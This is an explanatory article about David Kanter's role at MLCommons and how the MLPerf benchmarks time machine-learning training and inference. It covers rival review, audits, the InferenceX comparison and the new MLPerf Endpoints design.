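# David Kanter and the MLPerf benchmarks for machine-learning performance

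## Who is David Kanter, and what does MLPerf measure?

MLPerf is a family of tests that measure how fast, and in some cases how efficiently, computer systems train and run machine-learning models. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, develops the tests and publishes the results. David Kanter heads MLPerf at MLCommons and is the main public advocate for the tests. He previously wrote about processors and consulted for the companies that make them.

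A performance benchmark is a fixed task with agreed rules for timing it, so that buyers can compare machines with quite different designs. In machine learning, the main tasks to time are training and inference. Training uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model performs a task well enough. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Both usually happen on accelerators, chips built or adapted for machine learning, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs.

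Chip makers advertise accelerators by their peak speed, the number of arithmetic operations per second a chip would perform if all its circuits were always busy. In practice, a chip never sustains this speed because it has to wait for data from memory and for other chips across a network. Its actual speed also depends a good deal on how well the software divides up the work. Kanter (2021) reported in *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance* that newer software alone had made some single servers up to 2.1 times faster at MLPerf training tests, on identical hardware with the same peak speed.

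Even a measured processing rate can be misleading. An engineer can push more training examples through a system each second by using less precise arithmetic, or by processing more examples at once before each adjustment of the model. But the model may then need more passes over the data to become accurate, so training can take longer overall. Mattson (2019), in *ML Benchmark Design Challenges*, gave this as the reason MLPerf times a training run from start to finish. Mattson called this only the "least bad choice" because full runs are expensive and their timings vary.

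### From processor analyst to Head of MLPerf

Kanter was born in 1982 and grew up in Seattle, according to The Forecast's *Shaping the Future of Enterprise AI with Intellectual Curiosity* (2025), a profile from the software company Nutanix. He began writing for Real World Tech, a website for computer engineers, while studying mathematics, economics and computer science at the University of Chicago, and he ended up running the site after moving to Silicon Valley in 2005. His articles were technical. Closson (2010), in *Intel Sandy Bridge Architecture*, credited Kanter with one that analyzed a new Intel processor design and recommended it. That article, Real World Technologies' *Intel's Sandy Bridge Microarchitecture*, explains, for instance, why the chip's small store of already decoded instructions worked better than a similar device in the Pentium 4.

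Kanter also founded a startup that worked on microprocessors and compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) and was an early employee of the database firm Aster Data Systems. After closing the startup, he moved into consulting and "ended up falling in with" MLPerf, as he said in *Accelerating ML innovation at MLCommons*, a Practical AI podcast recorded in early 2021.

MLPerf already existed by then. A small group from Google, Baidu and a few universities had started it in early 2018. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) describes a conference room of researchers who had each published work on measuring machine learning, and who all doubted that an industry standard was feasible. One difficulty was that training involves chance, so the same job on the same machine takes a different amount of time on each run. Another was the variety of hardware. Harvard's engineering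 school counted at least 40 companies preparing new AI processors in MLPerf's early years, and their performance claims had no common unit. Kanter told Practical AI that the situation was "almost like the UN without their translation devices".

Patterson, Diamos and colleagues first presented the benchmark publicly in *MLPerf* (2018), at a conference in New York on 2 May 2018. AMD, Baidu, Google, Intel, two startups and researchers from five universities backed the launch, according to the release that MLCommons still hosts, which does not list Nvidia. The founders took the idea of using a suite of programs instead of a single one from SPEC, which computer companies had set up in 1988 to compare general-purpose processors. They took the idea of timing a run until the model reaches a set accuracy from DAWNBench, an earlier machine-learning benchmark.

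Kanter's first meeting came about two weeks after that presentation, at the Stanford faculty club. He gave this chronology himself in Kanter (2023), in *History*, an email exchange among early participants, in which Nvidia's Paulius Micikevicius dated the meeting to 17 May and called it Nvidia's first as well. Mattson's 2019 talk names six "founding leads", and Kanter is not among them:

- Peter Bailis and Matei Zaharia of Stanford
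- Greg Diamos of Baidu
- Peter Mattson of Google
- David Patterson of Berkeley and Google
- Gu-Yeon Wei of Harvard

Kanter does not dispute this. He told Practical AI that Mattson "really kind of dreamed it up". Recent introductions that present Kanter as the "founder" of MLPerf therefore oversimplify his role. He was an early organiser of MLPerf and a founder of MLCommons, which later took it over.

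In 2019 Kanter was one of seven chairs of the group that designed the Inference tests, and he also led the groups for phones and for power measurement. By July 2020 he was MLPerf's executive director (Kisaco Research, *MLPerf, MLCommons, and improving benchmarking*, 2020). MLCommons launched on 3 December 2020 with more than 30 founding members, and he became its executive director too. When the French chip company Kalray joined, it listed founding board members from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel, Nvidia and Harvard (Kalray, 2020).

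In June 2024 the board split the job. Rebecca Weiss, who had been working on MLCommons' new AI safety tests, became interim executive director, and Kanter became Head of MLPerf, reporting directly to the board. MLCommons said the change was meant to give MLPerf a leader with no other duties. Kanter (2024) wrote to members the same day, in *Re: MLCommons Leadership Evolution*, and named personal computers and cars as areas where he wanted the tests to grow. He still held the post in 2026, when he told theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that MLCommons had over 125 members, who fund it and settle its rules by consensus.

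MLPerf is a collective work, and Kanter is a co-author of both papers that define its main suites. The Training paper has 37 authors, with Mattson first and Kanter in the long alphabetical part of the list. On the Inference paper he is third, after Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard and Christine Cheng of Intel and ahead of the alphabetical part, which fits his role as a chair of the Inference group. He also co-wrote *MLPerf* (2020), a journal article on the design choices, with Mattson, Reddi and nine others. Working groups of engineers, most of them employees of member companies, chose the models, wrote the reference code and negotiated the rules. Kanter's distinct contribution has been to organise that work, keep competitors working together and explain the results to outsiders.

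### Kanter's clients

MLPerf's value depends on its being fair to every vendor, and Kanter has done paid consulting for several of them. The biography in his 2021 talk lists his consulting clients as Intel, Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, the chip-manufacturing equipment makers KLA and Applied Materials, "and many others". Intel and Nvidia both compete in MLPerf. CodeKind, an organisation whose board includes Kanter, says he has also been a litigation consultant for more than ten unnamed clients.

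It is unclear whether Kanter still works as a consultant. CodeKind's undated biography describes his consulting as past work, and TheBridge's *David Kanter*, written while he was still executive director, lists his position at Real World Insights, his consulting firm, as a past job. However, AI User Conference's *David Kanter*, from April 2025, credits him with "over two decades as President of Real World Insights" without mentioning that he has left. The Org's *David Kanter* also lists him as the firm's president, but that page still shows the job title he gave up in 2024.

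The clients compete with one another, which makes bias towards any one of them less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kanter is also not the only interested party. An undated copy of MLCommons' *Leadership* page lists people from Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Google, Alibaba and the chip startup Graphcore alongside him. MLCommons was not designed as a body of disinterested judges, so the fairness of its results depends on rivals writing the rules together and checking each other's work. How well that checking works matters more than Kanter's personal independence.

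### The suites

MLPerf at first measured only training. By 2021, Kanter described it as ranging from microwatts to megawatts, and more suites have been added since. Each suite tests its own kind of system and uses its own metric.

| Suite | System tested | Main metric | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Servers and large clusters of accelerators | Time to train | Training the language model DeepSeek V3 |
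| Inference: Datacenter | Servers | Throughput, in some tests under a latency limit | Answering questions with DeepSeek R1 |
| Inference: Edge | Smaller computers close to where the data arises, such as those in robots | Latency or throughput | Running an AI agent through a task of many steps |
| HPC | Supercomputers | Time to train a scientific model | Estimating the properties of a universe from simulated maps of its matter |
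| Tiny | Microcontrollers | Latency, with energy as an option | Recognising a spoken keyword |
| Mobile | Phones and tablets | Latency or throughput | Marking out the objects in a photograph |
| Storage | Data storage systems | Number of simulated accelerators kept busy | Supplying medical scans for training |
| Client | Personal computers | Wait for the first token, then tokens per second | Summarising a text with a language model |
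| Automotive | Computers for cars | Latency | Detecting objects in camera images |

**Training** is the oldest suite. An organisation submitting results gets a dataset, a model and a quality target, and its result is the time its system takes to reach that target. In 2021 a typical task was to train ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, until it labelled 75.9% of test images correctly. The tasks have since shifted towards language models, as the industry has. Version 6.0, released in June 2026, added DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). Version 6.1 followed on 16 November 2026. It covers language models, image generation, recommendation and the use of reinforcement learning to refine a trained model, according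 to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026). The same round includes ten results from Google, some on its own TPUs and some on Nvidia's GPUs (Google, 2026).

A Training result measures the performance of a complete system, including its processors, network, software and settings, rather than that of a single chip. In the 2021 talk, Kanter warned against dividing results by the number of chips to compare a machine of eight processors with one of four thousand, because efficiency falls as systems grow.

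MLPerf tests inference in four scenarios, each with its own metric, because people use trained models in different ways. A phone that labels what its camera sees handles one image at a time, so the delay on each image matters most. A translation website receives requests at random moments, and its operator wants to know how many the system can answer per second without making anyone wait too long. Sorting a stored photo collection keeps nobody waiting, so only throughput matters. The fourth scenario covers several streams of data arriving together, as from the cameras on a car.

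The latest Inference round, version 6.1, came out in September 2026. Its datacenter tests included the language models DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 2 70B (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). Its edge tests included one in which an AI agent works through a task over many turns (Daws, *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*, 2026). MLCommons has also begun to rebuild its inference tests under the name MLPerf Endpoints.

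The **HPC** (high-performance computing) suite applies the Training method to science. Its models learn from the output of large simulations, and the datasets run to terabytes, so moving data around the machine takes up a good part of the run. The suite therefore had a second metric, the number of copies of a model that a supercomputer can train per minute when training many at once. This is closer to how a research centre shares a machine among its users.

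The **Tiny** suite, launched in June 2021, tests microcontrollers, the very small chips inside sensors and household appliances. These chips often have well under a megabyte of memory. The suite's first tasks included spotting keywords, detecting a person in a small image, and detecting from a machine's sound that it is failing. Because many of these devices run on batteries, submitters can report energy per answer as well as speed. The **Mobile** suite comes as an app for Android and iOS.

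**Storage** measures how many accelerators a storage system can supply with training data before they have to wait for it. During training, accelerators read data in batches, and an accelerator stands idle if its next batch is late. Unlike the other benchmarks, Storage times no machine learning. Real accelerators would make the test too expensive for most storage companies, so the software simulates them. It reads the data as a training program would, but replaces the computation on each batch with a pause as long as a real accelerator would take.

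Accelerator utilisation is the share of the total running time spent in these pauses, and for most tasks it must be at least 90%. If a simulated accelerator needs 0.30 seconds per batch and the storage delivers one every 0.32 seconds, utilisation is about 94% and the run passes. If a batch arrives only every 0.40 seconds, utilisation drops to 75% and the run fails. The submitter adds simulated accelerators until the run fails, and reports the largest number that passed. Newer versions also measure how quickly a system saves and restores a partly trained model, because large training runs regularly save their progress in case a machine breaks down.

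**Client** and **Automotive** are more recent. Kanter has said he wants Client to be a test that every MLCommons member can run on their own devices. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive* page, carmakers are meant to use Automotive when they ask suppliers for quotations, to judge whether a part is powerful enough for a planned vehicle.

MLPerf offers power measurement as an optional addition to other suites, and first added it to Inference. A meter records the electricity the system uses during the test. Mattson gave an invented example in a 2019 talk. System Foo finishes a job in 10 minutes with one chip and draws 1,200 watts. System Bar takes 8 minutes with four chips and draws 400 watts. Bar is faster, though Foo gets far more out of each chip. But Foo uses 200 watt-hours for the job and Bar only about 53, so a buyer worried about the electricity bill should prefer Bar.

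Some of these suites are more active than others. Training and Inference had new rounds in 2026, and Storage, Automotive and Tiny had results in August or September 2025. People use Mobile and Client mainly as apps that anyone can run, so the dates of their rounds are a weaker sign of activity, but both have active working groups. HPC looks dormant. Its last round was in November 2023, and in September 2026 MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* site listed no HPC working group, although its menu still included HPC as a benchmark.

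## How does a test run become a published MLPerf result?

For every MLPerf result, the submitter downloads a reference version of the test, adapts it to its own hardware, runs it there, and sends in the code and logs. Rival submitters check the code and logs before MLCommons publishes the result. Two papers from 2019, one for Training and one for Inference, set out this method, and later rules have kept most of it.

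### Timing a training run

The clock in a training test stops when the model reaches the quality target. If it stopped after a fixed amount of computation instead, a submitter could switch to less precise arithmetic, finish early and win with a poor model. A short trial would not expose this. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that runs with different number formats can look alike for tens of passes over the data before their error rates separate, and that some formats never match the accuracy of full precision.

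A larger batch size (more examples per adjustment of the model) can also increase the computation needed for training. With batches of about 4,000 images, the image classifier ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes over the data to reach the first round's target of 74.9% accuracy. With batches of 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes, or about 30% more computation. Large batches can still be worthwhile because they allow a big cluster to split the work among more chips.

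The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the model reaches the target on validation data, which the system does not train on. The measured time excludes starting up the cluster, converting the data to a convenient format, and up to 20 minutes of building and compiling the model. MLPerf's public datasets are much smaller than industrial ones, so a large cluster can finish some tests in minutes, and compilation would take up an unrealistic share of the time if it counted. The 20-minute cap discourages compilers that are too slow for practical use.

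Mattson and colleagues set the targets close to the best accuracy then known for each model. Lower targets would have required less training, but accuracy fluctuates more early in training, so results would have depended more on luck. At least one recent language test is an exception. AMD describes the test that trains Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, as representing an early part of training, so its target is well short of what a finished model achieves.

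Training times vary between runs because each run starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, and because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. The 2019 rules therefore required five runs for vision tests and ten for all others. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. If five runs take 20, 21, 22, 24 and 30 minutes, the score is the mean of 21, 22 and 24, or about 22.3 minutes. Averaging all five would give 23.4 minutes because of the one slow run.

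The number of runs has changed since then. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, on version 3.0, lists 40 runs for a medical imaging test but only three for the large language model GPT-3. Dell explains elsewhere that the number depends on how much the times vary, how much a run costs and how likely it is to reach the target. With three runs, dropping the fastest and slowest leaves a single time. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, which lists tests up to version 5.0, describes the same averaging rule and puts the remaining error at roughly ±2.5% for imaging tests and ±5% for the rest, so a 3% lead on a language test could easily be chance.

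### Limits on tuning

Settings such as batch size and learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the model) affect how many passes the model needs. Finding good settings takes many trial runs, which favours companies with plenty of spare computing power. The rules therefore list the settings that submitters may change and restrict their values. The Llama 3.1 8B test lets submitters change three: batch size, learning rate, and the length of the warm-up period.

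During the review, submitters may also copy a rival's settings and resubmit, provided they change nothing else. Mattson and colleagues found that this improved several results in the first two rounds, and that settings sometimes carried over between quite different types of chip.

Later rules added a check for models that learn suspiciously fast. It uses reference convergence points, which Kanter listed among the additions in the 2021 talk. These record how much training the reference version needs to reach the target with given settings. A Closed division submission should need about as much, because its model must be mathematically equivalent to the reference. If it needs much less, the submitter may have changed something they shouldn't have, or may have been lucky.

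Dell describes the reference as a lower bound that a valid submission must not beat. MLCommons says it corrects the result by scaling it to the expected number of passes. For example, if the reference needs 40 passes and a submitter's run takes 36 passes and 36 minutes, the corrected time would be 40 minutes. The submitter still benefits from doing each pass quickly, but not from needing fewer passes.

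### Measuring inference

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the central tool, a load generator that MLPerf supplies to every submitter. This program sends requests to the system, records when the answers come back and determines whether the run was valid. Because it is separate from the submitter's code, every system receives the same traffic and is timed the same way.

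The load generator runs in two modes. In accuracy mode, the system works through the whole dataset and a script checks its answers. In performance mode, the load generator measures speed and normally discards the answers, because logging them all would slow the system down. Each of the four scenarios has its own pattern of requests:

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Metric in the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
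| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | Latency that 90% of requests stay within |
| Multistream | Several inputs together at a fixed interval, such as every 50 milliseconds | Number of streams the system can keep up with |
| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Requests per second within a latency limit |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs processed per second |

Kanter's 2021 slides marked multistream for removal from the edge tests, but the 2024 submission rules still listed it.

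In the server scenario, requests arrive independently of one another, following a Poisson distribution, so they sometimes bunch together, as visits to a website do. The score is the highest average rate at which no more than 1% of requests miss the latency limit, or 3% for translation. The first limits included 15 milliseconds for ResNet-50 and 250 for translation.

Checking the slowest 1% reliably takes a lot of requests. Reddi and colleagues calculated the number as a pollster calculates the size of a sample:

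n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the share of requests that must meet the limit, m is the margin of error, and z is about 2.576 for 99% confidence. They set m at one-twentieth of 1 − p. For p = 0.99, m is 0.0005 and n is 262,742, which they rounded up to 270,336. They also required five server runs and took the lowest score, but by 2024 the rules required only one run.

A system can lead in the offline scenario and trail in the server scenario because accelerators work most efficiently on large batches. Offline, the system has all the inputs at once and can group them into large batches. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random and the latency limit restricts how long the system can wait to fill a batch, so it often has to process smaller ones.

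Reddi and colleagues compared eleven systems, and all had lower throughput in the server scenario than offline. One system lost about 10% on image models, while another lost about half or more on every model tested. If the first handled 10,000 images per second offline and the second 12,000, the second would be 20% faster offline, but under the server scenario's latency limit it would handle about 6,000 and the first about 9,000. The loss also depends on the model. It averaged about 20% for ResNet-50 but was between 39% and 55% for translation, so a buyer cannot estimate server throughput by reducing every offline score by the same percentage.

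For language models, the difference can be much larger. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) lists interactive scenarios, which set tighter limits on how long the user waits, among that round's new tests. NVIDIA gives figures for DeepSeek R1 in version 6.0, from April 2026, of about 2.49 million tokens per second offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. These figures come from several entries and may not describe the same machine, so they are only a rough guide to how much the latency limits reduce throughput.

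### Accuracy limits and forbidden shortcuts

Most of the first inference tests required a system to keep at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy. For instance, the ResNet-50 reference model labels 76.46% of images correctly, so a submitter's version had to label at least 75.70% correctly. One small model for phones had a minimum of 98%, because it lost more accuracy when submitters used less precise arithmetic. By 2024, several tests came in two versions, with minimums of 99% and 99.9%. Accuracy above the minimum does not improve the score.

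The main permitted shortcut is quantization, storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. This reduces the data a chip has to move and lets it calculate faster. Submitters may use a small, fixed set of examples to decide how to convert the numbers. They may also rearrange data, combine operations and prepare the inputs before the clock starts. In a 2021 slide headed "Not a quantization contest!", Kanter asked submitters to describe a reproducible method for the conversion.

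The rules ban retraining the model to recover lost accuracy, as well as pruning, which removes parts of the model. Reddi and colleagues admitted that these bans can make a test less realistic, but they thought that without such limits, companies with large teams and plenty of training hardware would have too great an advantage.

Submitters may not store answers for reuse, although real services do. "I love you" is one of the most frequent requests to Google Translate, which doesn't translate it afresh each time. But the test datasets are small enough for a large system to store whole. The rules also forbid exploiting knowledge of the test itself, such as the fixed random seed that determines the order of requests.

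### Divisions and availability

The strict rules on models and tuning apply to the Closed division, which is meant for comparing systems. In the Open division, submitters work on the same task and dataset but may use another model or retrain the existing one, and in Inference they may also set a different quality target. They must document their changes. In the first Inference round, some Open submitters tried 4-bit arithmetic. Open results are generally not comparable, even with each other. The 2024 rules also included a Network division for datacenter inference, in which requests reach the system over a network.

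A separate label shows whether customers can get the system:

- **Available** systems are on sale or for rent. Under the 2024 rules they must have a price, and at least one outside customer must already have received or rented one. The software must be available too.
- **Preview** systems are close to release. The submitter has to enter the system again as Available, with equal or better performance, by the next round or the first one after 140 days, whichever is later. Otherwise the Preview result becomes invalid. In 2019 the period was 60 days.
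- **Research, Development, or Internal** covers prototypes and systems that a company built for its own use.

These labels matter to buyers because a Preview result may come from a machine they cannot yet order.

### Review by rivals

Submitters upload their results in encrypted form, so nobody sees a competitor's numbers before the deadline. Half an hour after the deadline, everyone who submitted receives a summary of all the results. The template schedule in MLCommons's 2024 submission rules then allows one week for filing objections, one for deciding them and one for corrections, with publication in the fourth week.

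Each submitter must review at least one other submission. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If the two sides cannot settle the objection, it goes to a review committee with a representative of every submitter. The committee tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If it fails, it votes, with one vote per organisation. Companies may vote on objections to their own results. Officials who have not submitted anything vote only to break a tie, and if none of them is able and willing, the tie is broken with a random number generator.

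MLCommons says this process relies on balancing interests rather than avoiding conflicts of interest. Rivals know enough to spot a rule violation and have a strong motive to report it, but they have less reason to object to a shortcut that most of them use.

The committee can require a fix, move a result to the Open division or ask the submitter to withdraw it. It may waive a fix that would change performance by less than 2% in total and would not alter the competitive order, as long as the submitter makes the fix in future rounds. A two-thirds vote can exclude a submission that the committee judges deceptive.

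Submitters can also withdraw their results until the third week of the review, well after they have seen everyone else's. They choose which tests to enter, and MLPerf publishes no overall score. The published tables may therefore omit results that a company found embarrassing. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because the committee's deliberations are confidential.

The first Inference round, in October 2019, shows what the review catches. Reddi and colleagues report that 14 organisations sent in more than 600 submissions and MLPerf cleared 595, of which 429 were in the Open division. In the Closed division, the review found about 40 issues in about 180 results, and MLPerf released 166 of those results. Some systems had missed the accuracy or latency limits, some had processed too few requests, and some submitters had misread the rules. Automatic checks found many of these problems,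 and the remaining work needed about three engineers. The number of issues is a good reason to review results, though later rounds may have had fewer because everyone was new to the rules in the first.

### Audits and corrections

Inference submitters must also run audit tests. One records a random sample of answers during the speed run and compares them with the answers from accuracy mode, to catch systems that give less accurate answers to gain speed. Another compares the system's speed on repeated inputs with its speed on unique ones to detect stored answers. A third changes the random seed to see whether performance depends on the official seed.

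The 2024 rules required two or three audit tests for older models such as ResNet-50, one for the language model Llama 2 70B, and none for the language model GPT-J or the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Kanter said in *MLCommons and MLPerf* (2025) that MLCommons audits "some of our benchmarks where it makes sense".

MLCommons releases the code and logs along with the results, which helps others check and repeat them. Kanter compared an unexplained result to a claim that he had jumped 50 feet in the air, which becomes believable once he mentions the trampoline and others can try it. Some submitters make their results easier to repeat. AMD, for example, has published step-by-step commands for its Training v5.1 results, including all ten runs of one test.

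Results can still change after publication. Any MLCommons member may object to a result if correcting a rule violation would reduce its performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, and if they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons keeps a public log of changed and invalidated results.

The review covers only part of what companies say about their results. MLCommons published short statements by the submitters with Training v6.0, but its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) notes that these do not reflect its own views. According to its *MLPerf Inference* page, MLCommons validates only the measured power consumption of the whole system, so a chip's rated power remains the vendor's own figure. Only members and official test partners can submit results for review. Others may run the tests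 and publish their scores, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to label each score "unverified".

### What reviewers cannot see

Reviewers read the code and logs, but the submitter operates the machine. Reviewers can't tell from these files whether the submitter picked unusually fast chips, or how many times it ran the test before choosing which runs to send in. Submitters also run the audit tests themselves. The load generator can detect changes to its own source code, but that doesn't prove that the system description matches the hardware used.

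An independent rerun would settle some of these doubts, and it is feasible for a single server on general sale. Few organisations could afford to rerun a test on a cluster of thousands of accelerators. A rerun may be impossible for Preview and research systems, because the rules let submitters use private software and identify it only by a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed. Outsiders can't rerun such a test until the company releases the software.

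## Do shared benchmarks speed up engineering and keep hardware claims honest?

One of the four parts of Kanter's case for MLPerf concerns engineers. In slides from September 2023, he wrote that benchmarking "aligns the entire community in pursuit of the same clear objective". If every company times the same job in the same way, engineers know what to work on and can tell whether a change has helped.

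In his interview with theCUBE, Kanter compared the market before MLPerf to buying a car when one seller quotes the time from 0 to 60, another mentions a turn signal and a third mentions airbags. A common test makes hardware claims comparable, and review by rivals makes them harder to fake.

Kanter also says that buyers have come to insist on the results. In Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), he recalls an executive at a large American bank saying that "no vendor steps in my door without having MLPerf numbers". He does not name the executive or the bank. In AIwire's *Nvidia GPUs Stay in Lead In Latest MLPerf Inference Results* (September 2021), vendors similarly said that more customers were asking about MLPerf and including it in requests for proposals. But vendors with good scores have a reason to say so, and neither account shows how much the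 scores affect what customers buy.

Kanter also made a more modest claim, which AIwire paraphrased: completing the tests can matter as much as the score, because it shows that every part of a system works as stated. This is easy to accept, since an accelerator can't train a model to the quality target unless its compiler, memory, network and software all work together. A table of peak speeds is no evidence that they do. However, completing the tests shows this only for the models they include.

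### How much faster have systems become?

Mattson and colleagues compared the first two Training rounds, v0.5 from December 2018 and v0.6 from July 2019. On the tests common to both, the fastest 16-chip systems became 1.3 times faster on average, even though MLPerf had raised some quality targets between rounds. The fastest systems of any size used about 5.5 times as many chips as before, so the record times fell much further. Mattson and colleagues acknowledged that some of the gain came from better test code and from rule changes, such as allowing a training method that works better with large batches, but they believed that much of the rest came from improvements to software that customers also use.

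Kanter has often compared such gains with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), a repost of a December 2021 IEEE Spectrum article, he said that training performance had "managed to dramatically outstrip Moore's Law". Denser transistors would explain little more than a doubling between the early rounds and June 2021, but the best results had improved 6.8- to 11-fold. His 2023 slides show gains of 4 to 10.1 times, depending on the test.

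A best result can improve simply because a company enters a larger machine, so comparisons on unchanged hardware are more informative. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, offers a recent one. NVIDIA compared its throughput per GPU in Inference v5.1 with that in v6.0, published about six months later, in April 2026:

| Model and scenario | v5.1, tokens per second per GPU | v6.0, tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
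|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

The gain on DeepSeek R1 came from software. Engineers merged some of the small programs that run on the GPU, made others faster, and spread the work of reading users' requests more evenly across the chips. The largest figure, which Nvidia advertised as "up to 2.7x", came from Nebius, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's hardware. The other three gains are much smaller.

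### Did MLPerf cause the gains?

These figures show that systems improved, but not what would have happened without MLPerf. Chip makers had strong commercial reasons to speed up popular models anyway. The GB300 was also new when it first appeared in the results, and software for a new chip can usually be improved a lot. Competition with other chips to beat the published DeepSeek R1 score probably doesn't explain the improvement, because only Nvidia's platform had a result when that test began. Nvidia and its partners may still have wanted to beat their own earlier score.

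In an April 2025 release carried by Business Wire, Kanter said that "the performance benchmarking feedback loop is working". The release reported that the best result on the Llama 2 70B test was 3.3 times faster than a year earlier and that the median score had doubled. Submissions to that test also grew 2.5-fold over the year, so the two medians describe different groups of systems, and part of the change may reflect who entered and what hardware they used.

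A stronger study would compare the same chips' progress on models that MLPerf tests with their progress on similar models that it doesn't. Even then, faster progress on the tested models could mean either that engineers made improvements they would otherwise have missed or that they tuned the system for the test in ways that help nobody else.

Some tuning carries over to customers' work. A faster routine for an operation that many language models share will speed up all of them. But settings that suit a test dataset's mix of short and long requests may do little for a customer whose requests look different, and a system set up for one latency limit may be wrong for a service with another. Nvidia's David Salvator said in 2021, according to AIwire, that the company's standard inference server was nearly as fast as "highly customized implementations". If so, using standard software reduced speed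 only slightly, at least on Nvidia's chips at that time. More recently, several Nvidia entries in v6.0 used open-source programs, so customers can get the same code, though they still have to find settings that suit their own work.

### Stale results and special software

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, built its own benchmark because inference software changes so quickly. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) argued in *InferenceMAX* that benchmarks run at a fixed time "quickly go stale", since software improvements can arrive days apart. The project is now called InferenceX. *About InferenceX* also complains that participants in static benchmarks often submit software "purpose-built for the benchmark itself". Neither passage names MLPerf, but MLPerf's inference rounds, held every six months, fit the description.

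The GB300 results support the complaint about staleness. Just before v6.0 came out, the published server result for DeepSeek R1 was only about 36% of the speed that Nebius was about to report on the same hardware. Vendors notice the delay too. The Decoder's *nvidia sets new mlperf records with 288 gpus* reports that AMD presented its v6.0 results alongside better ones obtained after the deadline, which reached 108% of the Nvidia B200's performance. AMD noted that MLCommons had not verified the later results.

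InferenceMAX at first ran its tests every night on hundreds of chips, using public inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang. SemiAnalysis asked AMD and Nvidia for settings close to those in their customer documentation, which limits special tuning. The number of combinations later grew too large for nightly runs, so InferenceX now repeats a test when its software or settings change. Each point on its charts links to a public log of the run that produced it.

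Vendors are also closely involved in this benchmark. AMD and Nvidia supplied hardware and engineers for the first version. AgentX, a newer InferenceX test that replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, runs on a tool that Nvidia maintains. Some results still rely on special software, too. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X beats the GB300 on performance per dollar over part of the range, using AMD's own inference engine. SemiAnalysis praised the result and urged AMD to add the improvements to vLLM, which more customers could use.

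An early dispute shows why such a project needs written rules. Some inference software compiles part of its code the first time it runs. Nvidia's DeepSeek settings included a warm-up phase that completed this compilation before timing began. AMD's did not, because AMD hadn't realised that SemiAnalysis would allow it. When AMD noticed, the three companies agreed to ban warm-up temporarily and make the test up to five times longer. One minute of compiling takes up 20% of a five-minute test but only 4% of a 25-minute one. Chen and colleagues called the confusion "our fault" for not being explicit. MLPerf's training rules had dealt with a similar problem years earlier by excluding up to 20 minutes of compilation from the measured time.

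InferenceMAX also provides better evidence for Kanter's claim about engineers than the speed records do, because it connects a public test to specific repairs in software that customers use. Chen and colleagues report that when they ran into problems with ROCm, AMD's software for its GPUs, AMD engineers supplied temporary fixes and then permanent patches. Nvidia's engineers fixed bugs too. However, SemiAnalysis is describing its own project, and working software is a lower bar than fast software.

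### MLPerf Endpoints

Kanter presented MLPerf Endpoints, a redesign of the inference tests, at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. He told Nutanix, one of the companies involved, that more than 35 partners had developed it in nine months. SemiAnalysis was already discussing its own test with AMD and Nvidia in July 2025. The two projects therefore overlapped, but there is no evidence that either prompted the other.

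In the older inference tests, the load generator runs on the same machine as the model and shares software with it. Endpoints uses a separate client that sends requests over a network to an API, the interface through which programs use a model. MLCommons says the system under test is "simply a URL". The same client can therefore measure a company's own servers, rented machines or a finished service whose hardware the customer never sees.

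Endpoints also presents its results as a graph, because a single score would hide a trade-off. A system that serves many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user receives them more slowly. Chen and colleagues compare this to choosing between a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own but carry very different numbers of people. Endpoints requires measurements at seven or more levels of load and plots throughput against interactivity, the number of tokens per second delivered to each user.

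The chart joins these points with steps instead of a smooth line. Suppose a system's total throughput is 9,000 tokens per second when each user receives 40, and 6,000 when each user receives 60. A straight line between the points would suggest 7,500 when each user receives 50, which nobody has measured. A buyer who needs 50 per user can rely only on the 6,000 measured at the faster setting, so the line would overstate the proven throughput by 25%. Kanter told Nutanix that showing only measured data prevents misrepresentation of 20% to 30%. MLCommons calls the unmeasured part "paper performance".

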